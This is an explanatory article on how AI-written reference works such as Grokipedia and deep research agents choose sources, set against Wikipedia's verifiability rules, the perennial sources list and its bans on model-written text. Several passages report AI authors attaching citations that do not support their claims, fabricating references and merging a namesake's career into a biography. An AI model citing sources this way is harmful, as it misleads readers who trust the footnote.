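# How AI systems that write reference works should judge source reliability

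## What is a reliable source, and how does an AI author choose one?

A reference work is a text that people consult for facts, such as an encyclopedia, a handbook or a long survey of a subject. Its writers take most of those facts from other texts, so much of their job is deciding which texts to trust, and for what. AI systems now do this job too. The best-known example is Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. An AI model called Grok drafts and revises the entries, and accepts or rejects the corrections that readers suggest. DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*, put Grokipedia's size at more than six million articles.

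### Reliability depends on the claim

*Source reliability* is how likely a source is to be right about a given kind of claim. A company's website is good evidence of the company's address, because the company knows its own address and loses customers by getting it wrong. The same website is poor evidence that the company's product is safe, because the company profits when people believe this, whether or not it is true. A single score for each publisher, such as eight out of ten for a newspaper, therefore misses how reliability varies between kinds of claim, however carefully someone works out the scores. Oberlin College Libraries' *Source Evaluation Techniques*, a guide for students, also says that reliability is not a fixed trait of a source and that students should ask how the source relates to their own question.

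A *credibility judgment* is a reader's or a model's belief about how reliable a source is. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) take the idea from 1950s communication research, which studied people's attitudes towards the source of a message. Such a belief can be wrong, as when someone trusts a handsome website about vitamin doses without knowing that a supplement seller wrote it. Likewise, a model's preference for government offices over social media users is a fact about the model, and someone still has to check whether a particular office has a particular number right.

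*Provenance* is the record of where a claim came from, including both the page cited and the original that page drew on. If an encyclopedia takes an unemployment rate from a newspaper, and the newspaper took it from the statistics office's monthly release, the full provenance names both. Provenance matters because it shows whether sources are *independent*, meaning that neither copied the other and they did not copy a common original. Two hospitals that each count their own patients are independent, but two newspapers that print the same news agency report amount to a single source.

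*Citation support* is whether the cited page contains what the text attributes to it. In November 2025, the fact-checking site PolitiFact found a clear failure in Grokipedia's entry on the Canadian singer Feist, which repeated Wikipedia's but added a line about her father dying in May 2021. The citation led to a ranking of Canadian indie rock songs that Vice had published in 2017, when her father was still alive. Vice may be a good source on indie rock, but the ranking contains nothing about his death. The opposite failure, which is harder to notice, occurs when the cited page supports the sentence but is wrong.

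Encyclopedists also sort sources by their distance from the facts. Wikipedia's no original research policy defines *primary sources* as original materials close to an event, such as census results. *Secondary sources* analyse primary ones, as a review article analyses a field's research papers. *Tertiary sources*, such as encyclopedias, summarise the other two. A source's category also depends on the claim it is cited for. A military historian's book about the Second World War is a secondary source on the war, but a primary source where the historian recalls serving in it.

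### The AI author

A *language model* is an AI system trained on text that writes by predicting what comes next. It can write an encyclopedia without consulting any sources, and *LLMPEDIA* (2026) describes a research project that does this deliberately. Using only what it learned in training, the model writes an article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush, with links to related subjects. It then writes articles on those subjects and repeats the process, producing an encyclopedia on the scale of a million articles. Because the process never involves choosing a source, the researchers could only check the articles afterwards, by comparing a sample of 20,092 claims with evidence they retrieved separately.

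Schuster and colleagues note that models often make things up when they write from memory. This is the usual reason for *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a search supplies documents and the model writes its answer from them. A *deep research agent* runs many searches, reads pages and writes a long report with citations. According to *QUEST* (2026), such an agent first breaks a complex task into intermediate goals, so it also decides what to look for.

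Several models may share the work. *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026) describes a system in which an orchestrator plans and assigns search tasks, readers extract information from the retrieved documents, an aggregator merges the extracts for each task into a short report, and a writer combines the short reports into a long one. The writer therefore works from summaries of extracts rather than from the pages it cites.

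Apart from experiments like LLMpedia, AI-written reference text comes in roughly three kinds:

- **Grokipedia** is a public encyclopedia. According to Adair (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Musk had Grok copy hundreds of thousands of Wikipedia articles and then add content from elsewhere on the internet.
- **Research prototypes** test how a machine might write an encyclopedia article properly. The best known is STORM, from Stanford University, which Shao, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models*, built to ask questions about a topic from several perspectives, search for answers, draw up an outline and write the article with citations.
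- **Deep research reports** are long answers that an agent writes to order, often for one reader. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Wiki Live Challenge*, had eleven such systems write Wikipedia-style articles in December 2025, and the best of them covered 30.76% of the facts in the human-written versions.

### From query to citation

*Deep Research* (2025), a survey of these agents, divides their work into planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation. Following a single source requires a finer division into six steps, which are easier to understand with an example.

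Suppose an agent is writing an article about Tarnbridge, an invented town, and needs its population. The national census counted 8,412 people there in 2021. A property firm's website gives 12,000, which is about right for the town plus the villages around it, as a note at the foot of the page explains. The local tourist board copied the figure but left out the note.

An agent's existing guess can bias its search query. If the model vaguely recalls the figure 12,000 from its training, it might search for "Tarnbridge population 12,000". The search will then favour pages containing that number, whereas "Tarnbridge census 2021" would have favoured the census. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) reports a controlled test of this danger. The researchers kept the question and documents fixed, gave some agents a wrong initial hypothesis, and tracked the queries, the pages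 opened and the final answers. In one case, an agent with the wrong hypothesis and an agent without it both opened the evidence against it, but still reached different answers.

A bad first search direction can be hard to recover from. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) traces each failed run of a search agent to the earliest stage at which the error became unrecoverable. On BrowseComp, a test of deliberately hard-to-find facts, about 78% of failures began with the choice of search direction. The share would probably be lower for facts that are easy to look up, such as a population, and the most common stage of failure differed between tests.

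A search engine's ranking can exclude the best source before the model has judged anything. *DeepPlanner* (2025) describes a search tool that returns ten results, each with a title, a web address and a snippet of text. The search company decides their order, and it did not design the ranking to favour whoever counts residents well. Suppose the property firm comes first, the tourist board second and the census table fourteenth. The census table ranks low because the census office publishes it as a spreadsheet with hardly any words for a search engine to match. An instruction to prefer official sources cannot help here, because the table never reaches the model.

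Designers can add a filter at this point. STORM, for example, discards untrustworthy results using rules based on Wikipedia's guideline on reliable sources. Such a filter might remove a forum post about Tarnbridge, but it would not recover the census table. It also doesn't remove bias from the remaining pages. Experienced Wikipedia editors who reviewed STORM's articles for Shao and colleagues still saw bias from the internet carry over into the text.

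The agent decides which search results to open from their titles, addresses and snippets. These give it little information, so it may open a page about a Tarnbridge in another country. Adair, a journalist who founded PolitiFact, found this kind of mix-up in a Grokipedia article labeled "fact-checked by Grok". It gave him 19 years in minor league baseball and a short stint managing the Chicago White Sox, both of which belonged to a namesake who died in 2002.

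An agent can open the right page and still miss part of it. DeepPlanner's browsing tool reads the first segment of a page, summarises what is relevant to the query, and then decides whether to continue. This saves a lot of reading, but an agent that finds "12,000" in the first segment has little reason to continue to the note about the villages.

**Weighing what the pages contain.** Suppose a later search does turn up the census table. The agent now holds 12,000, 12,000 and 8,412. A majority vote gives 12,000. But the tourist board copied the property firm, so the two pages count once, and the census office is the only one of the three that went out and counted people. (Strictly speaking there isn't even a disagreement, since the two numbers describe different areas.)

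Models already judge sources well in some respects. When Schuster and colleagues gave 13 models invented facts from invented sources, most favoured government offices and newspapers over private individuals and social media accounts. But simply repeating the less credible source's version could reverse that preference, and the tourist board supplies this kind of repetition. The order of sources may also matter. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (2026) lists among the typical errors of these agents a failure to cross-check discrepancies, with too much reliance on whichever source came early or stood out. In Tarnbridge's case, both habits make a model more likely to choose 12,000.

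An AI author can introduce errors when it writes the sentence. "Tarnbridge has 12,000 inhabitants" omits the date and the area the figure covers. "The population of Tarnbridge has fallen from 12,000 to 8,412" is worse, because it reports a decline that never happened, even though each number comes from a real page. Wikipedia forbids its editors to combine two sources in this way to imply something that neither contains.

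AI systems seem prone to mistakes when they merge documents. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) reports where mistakes arise inside three deep research systems. Components that summarised a single document made the fewest. In one system, AI-Q, the summaries that covered every document returned for a query had a mistake rate of 62.0%. Merging may not be the only cause, since two of the three systems ran their early components on much weaker models than their orchestrators. Later steps tend to carry early mistakes forward, which *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) names as a main cause of failure in the six agents it covers.

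Suppose an AI agent has written "Tarnbridge has 12,000 inhabitants" and has three pages it could cite. It cites the census table, which looks the most respectable but doesn't support the figure. This is arguably worse than no citation, because a reader who sees an official source beside the number has less reason to doubt it. The agent could also cite the tourist board, which does support the sentence, but this would hide where the figure came from. Or it could produce a *fabricated reference*, a citation to a page or work that never existed.

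An AI author could write "according to official figures" and link to nothing. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) examined 368,644 chatbot answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation. Of these, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. The saved conversations may not have kept every link that users saw, so the true gap is probably smaller. Research agents that write encyclopedia-style articles provide links much more often, but readers still have to check whether the linked pages support the claims. In the best system that Wang and colleagues tested, the linked pages fully supported about two thirds of the cited statements, and some of the shortfall came from pages that the checking software could not open.

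### Why an error costs more in a reference work

A wrong number in an encyclopedia gives every reader the same error, while one in a chat misleads a single person, who may well ask again later and get a different answer. Grokipedia had an estimated 6.7 million visits in June 2026, according to the web traffic figures that DiResta and Robertson cite.

Many of an encyclopedia's readers are machines. DiResta and Robertson point to a March 2026 analysis that found roughly 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in the output of other AI systems, most often ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode. Wikipedia had about 25 million, so Grokipedia's share is small, but the Columbia Journalism Review noted that a simple question to ChatGPT can already bring back Grokipedia's text. If Grokipedia had an article on Tarnbridge, its figure of 12,000 could pass into a chatbot's answer, then into a web page that somebody writes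 with the chatbot's help, and then into the search results of the next agent that looks up the town. That agent would find four or five pages that agree, where the first agent found two.

An encyclopedia, however, keeps its errors in one public place, where a resident of Tarnbridge can spot a mistake and report it, which nobody can do for an answer in a stranger's chat. This helps only if the reports lead to corrections. Grokipedia stopped processing reports around April 24, 2026. By August, DiResta and Robertson had counted 13,002 suggestions still marked "in review" among the pages they sampled, including requests to add that SpaceX had gone public in June. Updates resumed in late September.

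## How do Wikipedia's editors decide which sources to trust?

Like an AI author, Wikipedia gives readers no particular reason to trust the writer. Anyone can edit an article, many editors use pseudonyms, and a reader can't tell a chemistry professor from a teenager. Wikipedia's editors therefore require that an article contain only what someone else has already published, and they debate on public pages which sources are acceptable.

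### The written rules

Wikipedia's verifiability policy requires that readers be able to check everything in an article against a reliable published source. A resident of Tarnbridge, the invented town from the previous section, could knock on every door and correctly count 8,412 people, but still couldn't add the number to the article, because readers couldn't check it. An older version of the policy called this "verifiability, not truth", which is easy to misread, because editors do care whether a statement is true. But strangers on the internet struggle to agree on that, while they can usually agree on whether a book contains a particular fact.

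The burden of proof falls on whoever adds the material. That editor must cite a source for every quotation, anything contentious about a living or recently dead person, and anything that another editor has challenged or is likely to challenge. The source must *directly support* the text, meaning that it contains the information explicitly. Anyone may delete a sentence that lacks such a citation, without first showing that it is false. Under this rule, an editor could have deleted Grokipedia's line about the death of Feist's father within minutes.

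Under the policy, a source is reliable if it is independent of the subject and has "a reputation for fact-checking and accuracy". Editors look for that reputation in the work, its author, the publication and the publisher, because one of these can have a good reputation when another doesn't. For example, a respected newspaper may run a column by someone who knows nothing about the subject, and a respected medical journal may carry a supplement that a drug company paid for and the journal's own editors never checked.

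A source's reliability also depends on the claim it is cited for. A history of Tarnbridge's railway might be the best source on when the station opened but give a careless figure for the population, because its author mentioned it only in passing and had no reason to check it carefully.

The more surprising a claim, the more an editor needs. An exceptional claim requires several high-quality sources, and the policy lists warning signs, such as an apparently important event that mainstream outlets haven't covered, or a theory whose supporters allege a conspiracy to silence them. (A footnote traces the idea to the philosopher David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that a wise man proportions his belief to the evidence.)

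When reliable sources disagree, editors are supposed to report that Smith argues one thing and Jones another, instead of deciding who is right. They give each view space roughly in proportion to its prominence among reliable sources, and can leave out a view that only a tiny minority holds. They still have to judge how prominent each view is, and they often argue about that.

Wikipedia's editors prefer secondary sources because of the ban on original research. Someone who writes an article straight from court transcripts or census tables has to analyze them, deciding which parts matter and what they mean together, and an anonymous volunteer may do this badly. A historian's book about a trial contains the same kind of analysis, but it has a named author and a publisher. Editors may still use primary sources for plain facts, such as the date of a verdict.

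Wikipedia has stricter sourcing rules for claims about living people and for medicine. Editors must remove poorly sourced contentious claims about living people at once, rather than tag them "citation needed" and wait for a source. Jimmy Wales, Wikipedia's co-founder, argued for this approach in a 2006 email, where he complained of editors who tagged "I heard it somewhere" information that they should have deleted. Editors may also never use a self-published work, such as a blog, as a source about a living person other than its author, even if the author is an expert. Medicine has its own sourcing guideline, which matters in the example below.

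Finally, editors may not cite Wikipedia itself, in any language, or websites that copy it, or publications that rely on it. This rule guards against *circular citation*, in which a claim appears to be confirmed by sources that got it, directly or indirectly, from the work that first made it. Suppose an editor adds an unsourced founding date to the article on Tarnbridge. A local reporter copies the date, and a second editor then cites the reporter's story as proof. The date now has a citation, although nobody has checked it. Under the policy, editors should instead read the sources cited in the Wikipedia article, confirm that they support the claim, and cite them directly.

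### Four sources on a drug's side effects

Suppose an editor is writing about an invented migraine drug, Tarvexin, and wants to tell readers whether it can damage the liver. The editor has found four sources:

- a press release from the manufacturer, announcing that patients tolerated the drug well and that none had a liver injury;
- the clinical trial behind the announcement, which followed 300 patients on the drug for twelve weeks and found no liver injuries;
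- a newspaper story headlined "New migraine pill is safe for the liver";
- a systematic review, meaning a study that gathers all the trials that fit criteria set in advance, which covers 9,000 people who took the drug in 14 trials. Nine of them had a liver injury, and nobody on a placebo did.

Three of the four point to a harmless drug, so a majority vote gets this wrong.

The press release is the easiest source to rule out, because the company published it without any outside check and earns money if readers believe it. An editor could still cite it for what the company announced and when, since policy allows self-published sources as evidence about themselves if the material isn't unduly self-serving.

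The newspaper story may only repeat the company's announcement, even though journalists are independent of the company. Wikipedia's guideline on medical sources warns that newspapers may base such stories uncritically on a press release. Wiki Education's *poor medical sources*, a training page from a nonprofit that teaches students and academics to edit Wikipedia, tells newcomers to avoid the popular press altogether for biomedical information.

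Newcomers may be more surprised that they should also avoid the trial, since it appeared in a good journal and its authors examined patients. But the training page rules out nearly all papers in medical journals except reviews, including papers by top researchers in top journals, though it adds that this doesn't make them bad science.

Suppose Tarvexin injures the liver of one patient in 1,000. The chance that all 300 patients in the trial escape injury is then 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, so a trial with no injuries is the likely result even though the drug harms some people. With the usual 95% confidence, zero injuries among 300 patients rules out only a rate above roughly one in 100. The review covers thirty times as many patients, enough for a rare injury to show up.

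So the editor cites the review and writes that about one in 1,000 people who took Tarvexin in trials had a liver injury. The trial doesn't contradict this, and neither do the press release and the newspaper when read as reports about 300 people. Writing "Tarvexin causes liver failure" would break the rule on direct support, because the review counted liver injuries of any severity.

The preference for reviews is a shortcut, and it can fail. A review may be out of date, pool badly run trials, or have authors paid by the manufacturer. If a new drug has no review, the editor must either leave the matter out or cite the trial and make clear how small it was. Sensible editors could disagree about which to do, and they would have to work it out on the article's discussion page.

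### The perennial sources list

Wikipedia's editors kept having the same arguments about the same newspapers and websites, so in 2018 they started the *perennial sources list* to record the outcomes. The list is an information page, which has less standing than a policy or guideline, and it covers only sources that editors have discussed repeatedly.

A rating starts with a discussion on the Reliable Sources Noticeboard, a public forum where any editor can ask whether a source is reliable enough to support a particular statement. Participants bring evidence, such as stories that an outlet got wrong and never corrected. For more important decisions, they open a *request for comment*, a formal discussion that other editors are invited to join. At the end, someone assesses what consensus there is. The list then gives the rating, a short summary and links to the archived discussions, so anyone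 who doubts a rating can read how editors reached it.

| Rating | What it means for an editor | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generally reliable | Has a reputation for accuracy and fact-checking | The Wall Street Journal, The Guardian, Al Jazeera |
| Marginally reliable | Editors haven't agreed, or it depends on the circumstances | National Review, Salon |
| Generally unreliable | Normally don't use it, and never for facts about a living person | The Federalist, Daily Kos |
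| Deprecated | Don't use it for facts, with narrow exceptions | Daily Mail, Occupy Democrats, Grokipedia |
| Blacklisted | The software rejects edits that link to it | Natural News, ZoomInfo |

Wikipedia's editors can deprecate a source or blacklist it, and people often confuse the two. When a source is deprecated, editors have formally agreed to stop using it for facts, but the software still accepts it. For example, editors may still cite Occupy Democrats, a left-wing American site, for its own opinions, according to its entry on the list. Blacklisting is a technical block, so an editor who tries to save a link to a blacklisted site gets an error message. Wikipedia's deprecated sources page describes blacklisting as a separate mechanism, mostly for sites whose links people have spammed across the encyclopedia. Some sites, including Breitbart News, are both deprecated and blacklisted.

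Editors have to judge each use of a source, even one with a top rating on Wikipedia's list of rated sources. The New York Times has a top rating, but an editor who cites it still has to check that the article supports the sentence it's cited for, and shouldn't use it for a drug's side effects when a systematic review exists.

Editors aren't supposed to delete a citation just because its source is rated generally unreliable, since such a site can still be good evidence of what its owner believes. There have been mass removals, though. In February 2026 Wikipedia blacklisted archive.today, a site that stores copies of web pages, and began removing some 695,000 links to it, after the site had altered some of its copies. Readers can't rely on an altered copy to check what the original page contained.

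Many ratings apply only to certain subjects or periods. Editors consider the New York Post marginally reliable on entertainment and generally unreliable on everything else. The technology site CNET has three ratings: generally reliable before October 2020, no consensus for the two years after Red Ventures bought it, and generally unreliable from November 2022, when it began publishing error-ridden, AI-written articles. The list's instructions therefore direct editors to each entry's written summary, which is more specific than its coloured icon, and to the discussions themselves when in doubt.

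### The Daily Mail decision

The best-known rating is of the Daily Mail, one of Britain's biggest newspapers, and it is older than the list. In February 2017, after a formal discussion, editors of the English Wikipedia decided to stop using the paper as a source in most cases. Supporters of the ban cited its "reputation for poor fact checking, sensationalism, and flat-out fabrication". Opponents said the paper was reliable on some subjects and might have been more reliable in the past.

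Opponents of a general ban on the Mail had a point. If reliability depends on the claim, one verdict on a whole newspaper is bound to be wrong about some of its contents. The Mail's report of a football result from 1962, for example, is probably correct. The case for the ban is mainly practical. Fabrication differs from carelessness or political slant because an editor can allow for a slant but can't tell from the page which details somebody made up. If a fact in the Mail is true and important, another newspaper has probably printed it too, so the encyclopedia loses little by excluding the Mail. This last argument is weaker when applied to the paper's exclusive stories and older archive.

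Under the decision, use of the Mail is "generally prohibited, especially when other more reliable sources exist", but editors can still cite it in articles about the Mail itself.

The newspaper strongly contested the ban, while Wales defended it and accused the paper of "running stories that simply aren't true". An editorial in The Times argued that the editors seemed less concerned with accuracy than with the Mail's opinions. Editors reaffirmed the decision in 2018 and deprecated the Mail's sister paper, The Mail on Sunday, in 2020. By then the Mail had become the model for later cases. The entry on Occupy Democrats, for example, records a consensus to deprecate the site "à la the Daily Mail".

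### Is the list fair?

Critics on the American right have made the same charge about the list as a whole. In 2019 editors deprecated several outlets that supported Donald Trump, including The Epoch Times, One America News Network and The Gateway Pundit. In 2025 the Media Research Center, a conservative group, called the list a blacklist biased against conservative outlets.

Defenders can point out that left-wing sites such as Occupy Democrats, The Grayzone and MintPress News are deprecated too, and that two conservative papers, The Wall Street Journal and The Daily Telegraph, have the top rating. These examples disprove the crudest version of the charge, that editors reject whatever the right publishes, but they don't show that editors hold both sides to one standard. To show that, one would need to know how often outlets with the same rating get their facts wrong.

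The long dispute over Fox News shows how hard that standard is to apply. In 2010 editors decided that the network was politically biased but generally reliable. Wikipedia's rules depend on this distinction, since a source may have strong opinions and still check its facts. In 2020 editors withdrew the "generally reliable" rating for its coverage of science and politics, partly because it had played down the COVID-19 pandemic and reported nonexistent "no-go zones" for non-Muslims in British cities. They rated Fox marginally reliable on those subjects in 2022 and generally unreliable by June 2024. The debates ran to hundreds of thousands of words. Some participants argued, correctly, that a steady number of errors and retractions is normal for a reliable news outlet, but nobody has fixed how many errors are too many.

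Two studies of whether Wikipedia's sourcing is biased reach somewhat different conclusions. *Polarization and reliability of news sources in Wikipedia* (Yang and Colavizza, 2022) analyzed nearly 30 million citations in the English Wikipedia and found a moderate but systematic liberal lean in the news outlets that editors cite. The lean remained after accounting for each outlet's factual reliability, so it's hard to attribute all of it to conservative outlets making more errors. But the study measured citations rather than source ratings, and editors might cite liberal newspapers more out of reading habit even if the ratings were perfectly fair.

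*High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that they mostly agreed. This agreement makes judging the reliability of sources look less arbitrary. If Wikipedia's editors had invented their standards to punish political opponents, we would expect outside raters to rank outlets quite differently from one another, or at least from Wikipedia. But the raters may share a political outlook or consult each other's work, in which case the six sets aren't independent.

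A third line of research concerns who stays to vote. The political scientist Sverrir Steinsson argued in 2023 that by ruling on sources and contested labels, Wikipedia became firmly opposed to pseudoscience and conspiracy theories, and came to look liberal in American terms. Editors who lost these disputes grew discontented, and many left. Steinsson calls them the "pro-fringe camp", a category that includes supporters of both conspiracy theories and conservatism. Conservatives might reasonably object to that grouping. Each departure makes the next decision easier for those who remain. This improves the encyclopedia when the editors who left were wrong about vaccines, but if they were right about a newspaper, fewer editors remain to make the case for it.

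Critics complain that a few people run the list. The writer Ashley Rindsberg called it the "creation of a single influential editor" in 2024, and others object that nobody knows who the volunteers are or who vetted them. The biggest decisions involve more people. In 2024, 120 editors spent two months debating the reliability of the Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American Jewish organisation that campaigns against antisemitism. They rated it generally unreliable on the Israeli–Palestinian conflict but still generally reliable on hate groups and extremism in the United States. More than 40 Jewish organisations criticised the decision, which the ADL described as part of a campaign to delegitimise it. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, replied that it doesn't intervene in such decisions. Even 120 people are a tiny share of Wikipedia's editors, let alone its readers.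 The best reply to the critics is that the editors argue in public, so anyone can look for the weak step in their reasoning, which most publishers and AI companies don't allow.

Coverage may be the more serious weakness for anyone outside the English-speaking world. An outlet gets onto the list only after editors have argued about it repeatedly, so a careful weekly paper in Ghana or in Tarnbridge may have no entry because nobody has had reason to complain about it. Groups of editors fill some gaps with lists for their own subjects, such as video games. The English Wikipedia's ratings also don't apply to editions in other languages. The Persian Wikipedia relies heavily on Iranian state media. In 2022 a European Union team that tracks disinformation found that the Russian, Arabic, Spanish, Portuguese and Vietnamese editions cited pro-Russian sites that the English Wikipedia blocks.

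There is good evidence that the ratings change what editors cite. In *Longitudinal Assessment of Reference Quality on Wikipedia*, Baigutanova and colleagues (2023) found that the median lifespan of a citation fell by more than two thirds once its source was deprecated or blacklisted. This doesn't show whether articles became more accurate, because the measure relies on the ratings being correct, and an editor who deletes a bad citation may replace it with a better one or leave the sentence without a source.

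### Rules against model-written text

Language models gave editors a new problem, because a model can produce a well-formatted article with plausible footnotes in seconds, while a volunteer may need an hour to check it. In August 2025, the English Wikipedia began allowing administrators to delete obviously machine-written, unreviewed pages without the usual week of discussion. After another discussion that October, editors adopted a two-sentence guideline telling people not to use large language models to generate new articles from scratch. The guideline did not address using a model to rewrite an entire existing article.

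On March 20, 2026, Wikipedia's editors adopted a new guideline that prohibits using language models to generate or rewrite article content. Maiberg, in *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*, reported a vote of 40 to 2, and Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*, described overwhelming support in a discussion among more than 40 editors.

Wikipedia's ban on AI-generated content has two exceptions, which Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026) quotes in full. Editors may ask a model for basic copyedits to their own writing if they review the suggestions and the model adds no content. They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia. heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist* adds that the translator must know the other language well enough to confirm the translation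 and must check the original article's sources.

The guideline's main reason is that model-written text often violates the core content policies, in large part through its sourcing. According to the guideline, even copyediting is risky, because a model may change the meaning so that the cited sources no longer support the text. For example, a model asked to tidy up the sentence about Tarvexin might change "about one in 1,000 people who took Tarvexin in trials had a liver injury" to "Tarvexin rarely harms the liver". The footnote would stay the same, but the new sentence omits the number and the fact that it comes from trials, and the cited review may contain nothing that justifies "rarely" for patients in general.

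林 (2026), in the Taiwanese news report *維基百科志工清理AI文章，偵測後仍要逐項查來源*, describes a model-written passage in the Wikipedia article on the beetle *Estola albosignata*. The passage cited German and French works that existed but were off topic, and the French one was about a different organism. An editor who only checked that the references were real would have let the passage through.

Such cases are handled by volunteers in WikiProject AI Cleanup, which began in 2023 and has over 200 registered members, according to The Decoder's *German Wikipedia bans AI-generated content*. They look for suspicious phrasing, then read the cited sources and check the same author's other edits. Detection software helps them decide where to look, but it misses some AI text and flags some human writing, and 林 notes that even a very high score isn't valid grounds for speedy deletion. Under the March guideline, editors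 need more than style to justify sanctions, because some people write like a language model, and they should consider whether the text complies with the content policies. In practice, editors applying a rule about who wrote a text often end up checking whether its sources support it.

Scale was another reason. In early March 2026, a suspected bot called TomWikiAssist wrote several articles and edited other pages. "An AI agent can just run wild 24 hours per day," Lebleu, the editor who proposed the guideline, told Adair. Wales gave a different reason in June, telling the news agency AFP that newer models make things up less often but that the problem is still "very, very bad" (Kitson, 2026, *Wikipedia won't let AI edit articles, co-founder says*).

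Better models would weaken that objection. But an editor known as Barkeep49 also told Adair that Wikipedians think it's important for people to write their encyclopedia, and better models wouldn't change that. Anyone who cites the ban as evidence about how well models handle sources should distinguish between these two motives.

The German Wikipedia had already gone further. Its community vote ended on February 15, 2026, with 208 in favour and 108 against, and the resulting rule covers discussion pages as well as articles. Some opponents thought such a sweeping change should need two thirds of the votes, which would have been 211. German editors may still use a model to check spelling and grammar, to translate from other editions if they check the whole translation, and to do research if a person evaluates the results. They may not cite outside texts that are recognisably AI-generated. Critics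 replied that nobody can enforce a ban without a dependable way to detect such text.

### Which of these rules could a machine apply?

A program can already apply rules that only require matching a web address against a list, as the spam blacklist does. Journalists at the French news site Next identified about 20,000 French-language news sites that rely heavily on AI-generated text. LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026) reports that French Wikipedia had more than 30,000 references to 2,187 of them. Wikimédia France then joined Next to build a moderation tool against such sites, which Truong (2026) announced in November in *IA et faux médias*. Editors could not have debated 20,000 sites one at a time on a noticeboard, but people still had to decide what belonged on the list before a program could do the matching.

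A program can also apply the ban on citing Wikipedia and its copies, at least for copies that somebody has identified. It can apply much of the preference for systematic reviews too, because medical databases label reviews and trials. An AI author could also load the perennial sources list, as researchers do to score Grokipedia's citations, or use it to weight sources automatically. It would have to read the list's summaries as well as its icons. For example, a program that stored a single rating for CNET would either reject a sound product review from 2015 or accept a machine-written one from 2023.

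Someone or something has to read a source to check whether it directly supports a claim, so matching alone isn't enough. But this check rarely requires debate. For example, two careful readers of the Vice ranking would agree that it doesn't mention the death of Feist's father.

Other rules depend on judgments for which the policy gives no measure. Editors have to decide whether a claim is exceptional, how prominent a minority view is, and when an advocacy group's campaigning undermines its reputation for accuracy. A language model can write an answer to any of these questions, perhaps a well-argued one. The noticeboard adds people who can object, including some who have read the outlet for years or speak the language it publishes in. It also provides a record that later editors can reopen when the outlet changes, as they did with CNET.

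A program that relies on the finished ratings must also decide how to treat unrated sources, such as Tarnbridge's weekly newspaper. Treating them all as unreliable would exclude the work of the only reporter who attends the town council's meetings, while treating them all as acceptable would let in most of the 20,000 sites that Next found.

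## Which sources do AI-written encyclopedias cite?

Most of the evidence on how AI-written encyclopedias choose their sources comes from Grokipedia. It is public and covers many of the same subjects as Wikipedia, so researchers can compare the two sites' citations article by article. Grokipedia had 885,279 articles when it launched on October 27, 2025, and now has more than six million, so figures from its first week may no longer describe it.

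### What xAI set out to do

Musk wanted to replace Wikipedia, which he considered politically biased. He had attacked it as an "extension of legacy media propaganda" and promised that his own encyclopedia, Grokipedia, would aim for the whole truth and nothing else, as Triedman and Mantzarlis recount in *What did Elon change?* (2025). The day after Grokipedia launched, he posted that it would exceed Wikipedia by "several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy".

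According to PolitiFact, Musk said on a podcast that week that his team had told Grok to go through the million most popular Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". Grok was to fix mistakes and add context using whatever was publicly available on the rest of the internet. Musk didn't explain which parts of the internet Grok should trust. Its sources could range from census offices to forums, so whether Grok corrects Wikipedia or damages it depends largely on how well it distinguishes reliable sources from unreliable ones.

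### The launch version

Triedman and Mantzarlis, of Cornell Tech, downloaded 883,858 Grokipedia articles between October 28 and 30, 2025, which was 99.8% of the site. They compared these with the English Wikipedia articles of the same title and looked up the cited websites in Wikipedia's perennial sources list, where editors rate sources that they have often argued about. (Triedman also works part-time as a contractor for Wikimedia Enterprise, which belongs to Wikipedia's host, but did this study independently.)

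| October 2025 | Wikipedia | Grokipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Citations to "generally reliable" sources | 12.7% | 7.7% |
| Citations to "generally unreliable" sources | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Citations to blacklisted sources | 0.04% | 0.1% |
| Articles with at least one blacklisted source | 0.6% | 5.5% |
| The same, for articles not marked as adapted from Wikipedia | 0.9% | 11.7% |

Only about one in six citations on Wikipedia and one in eight on Grokipedia are to sources with one of these three ratings. The list covers 880 websites, and most citations in both encyclopedias are to sites that aren't on it.

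The last row needs explaining. At launch, 56% of Grokipedia's articles had a footer saying they were adapted from Wikipedia, and these were close to copies. The other articles differed more, so they give a better idea of how Grok chooses sources on its own. But the footer didn't mark every copied article. The one on India's Mejia Thermal Power Station lacked it but reproduced Wikipedia's text, including the typo "Commissioned on 1996".

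Grok rewrote some kinds of articles more often than others. In a sample of 30,000, articles with Wikipedia's top quality ratings were far more likely to lack the footer than short, unfinished ones. So were biographies and articles on politics, history and religion, while Grokipedia mostly adapted Wikipedia's articles on biology, computing and sport. Grok was therefore choosing its own sources mainly on contentious subjects, and often where Wikipedia's article was already good.

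### Shares of citations and shares of articles

Blacklisted sources make up 0.1% of Grokipedia's citations but appear in 5.5% of its articles. The second figure is higher because an article counts if even one of its citations leads to a blacklisted site, so articles with more citations are more likely to count.

Suppose a share *p* of all citations is bad and the bad ones are distributed at random. The probability that an article with *n* citations has at least one bad one is then 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 0.1%, this is about 2% for an article with 20 citations and nearly 10% for one with 100, even if both were written with equal care.

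At launch, the median Grokipedia article without the Wikipedia footer was about 4.6 times as long as its Wikipedia counterpart, judging by their outlines. If citations had grown in proportion to length and Grok had been as selective as Wikipedia's editors, the share of these articles with a blacklisted source would have risen from 0.9% to 1 − 0.991^4.6, or about 4%. It rose to 11.7%. Length therefore probably explains a good part of the increase, but Grok also seems to have been less selective.

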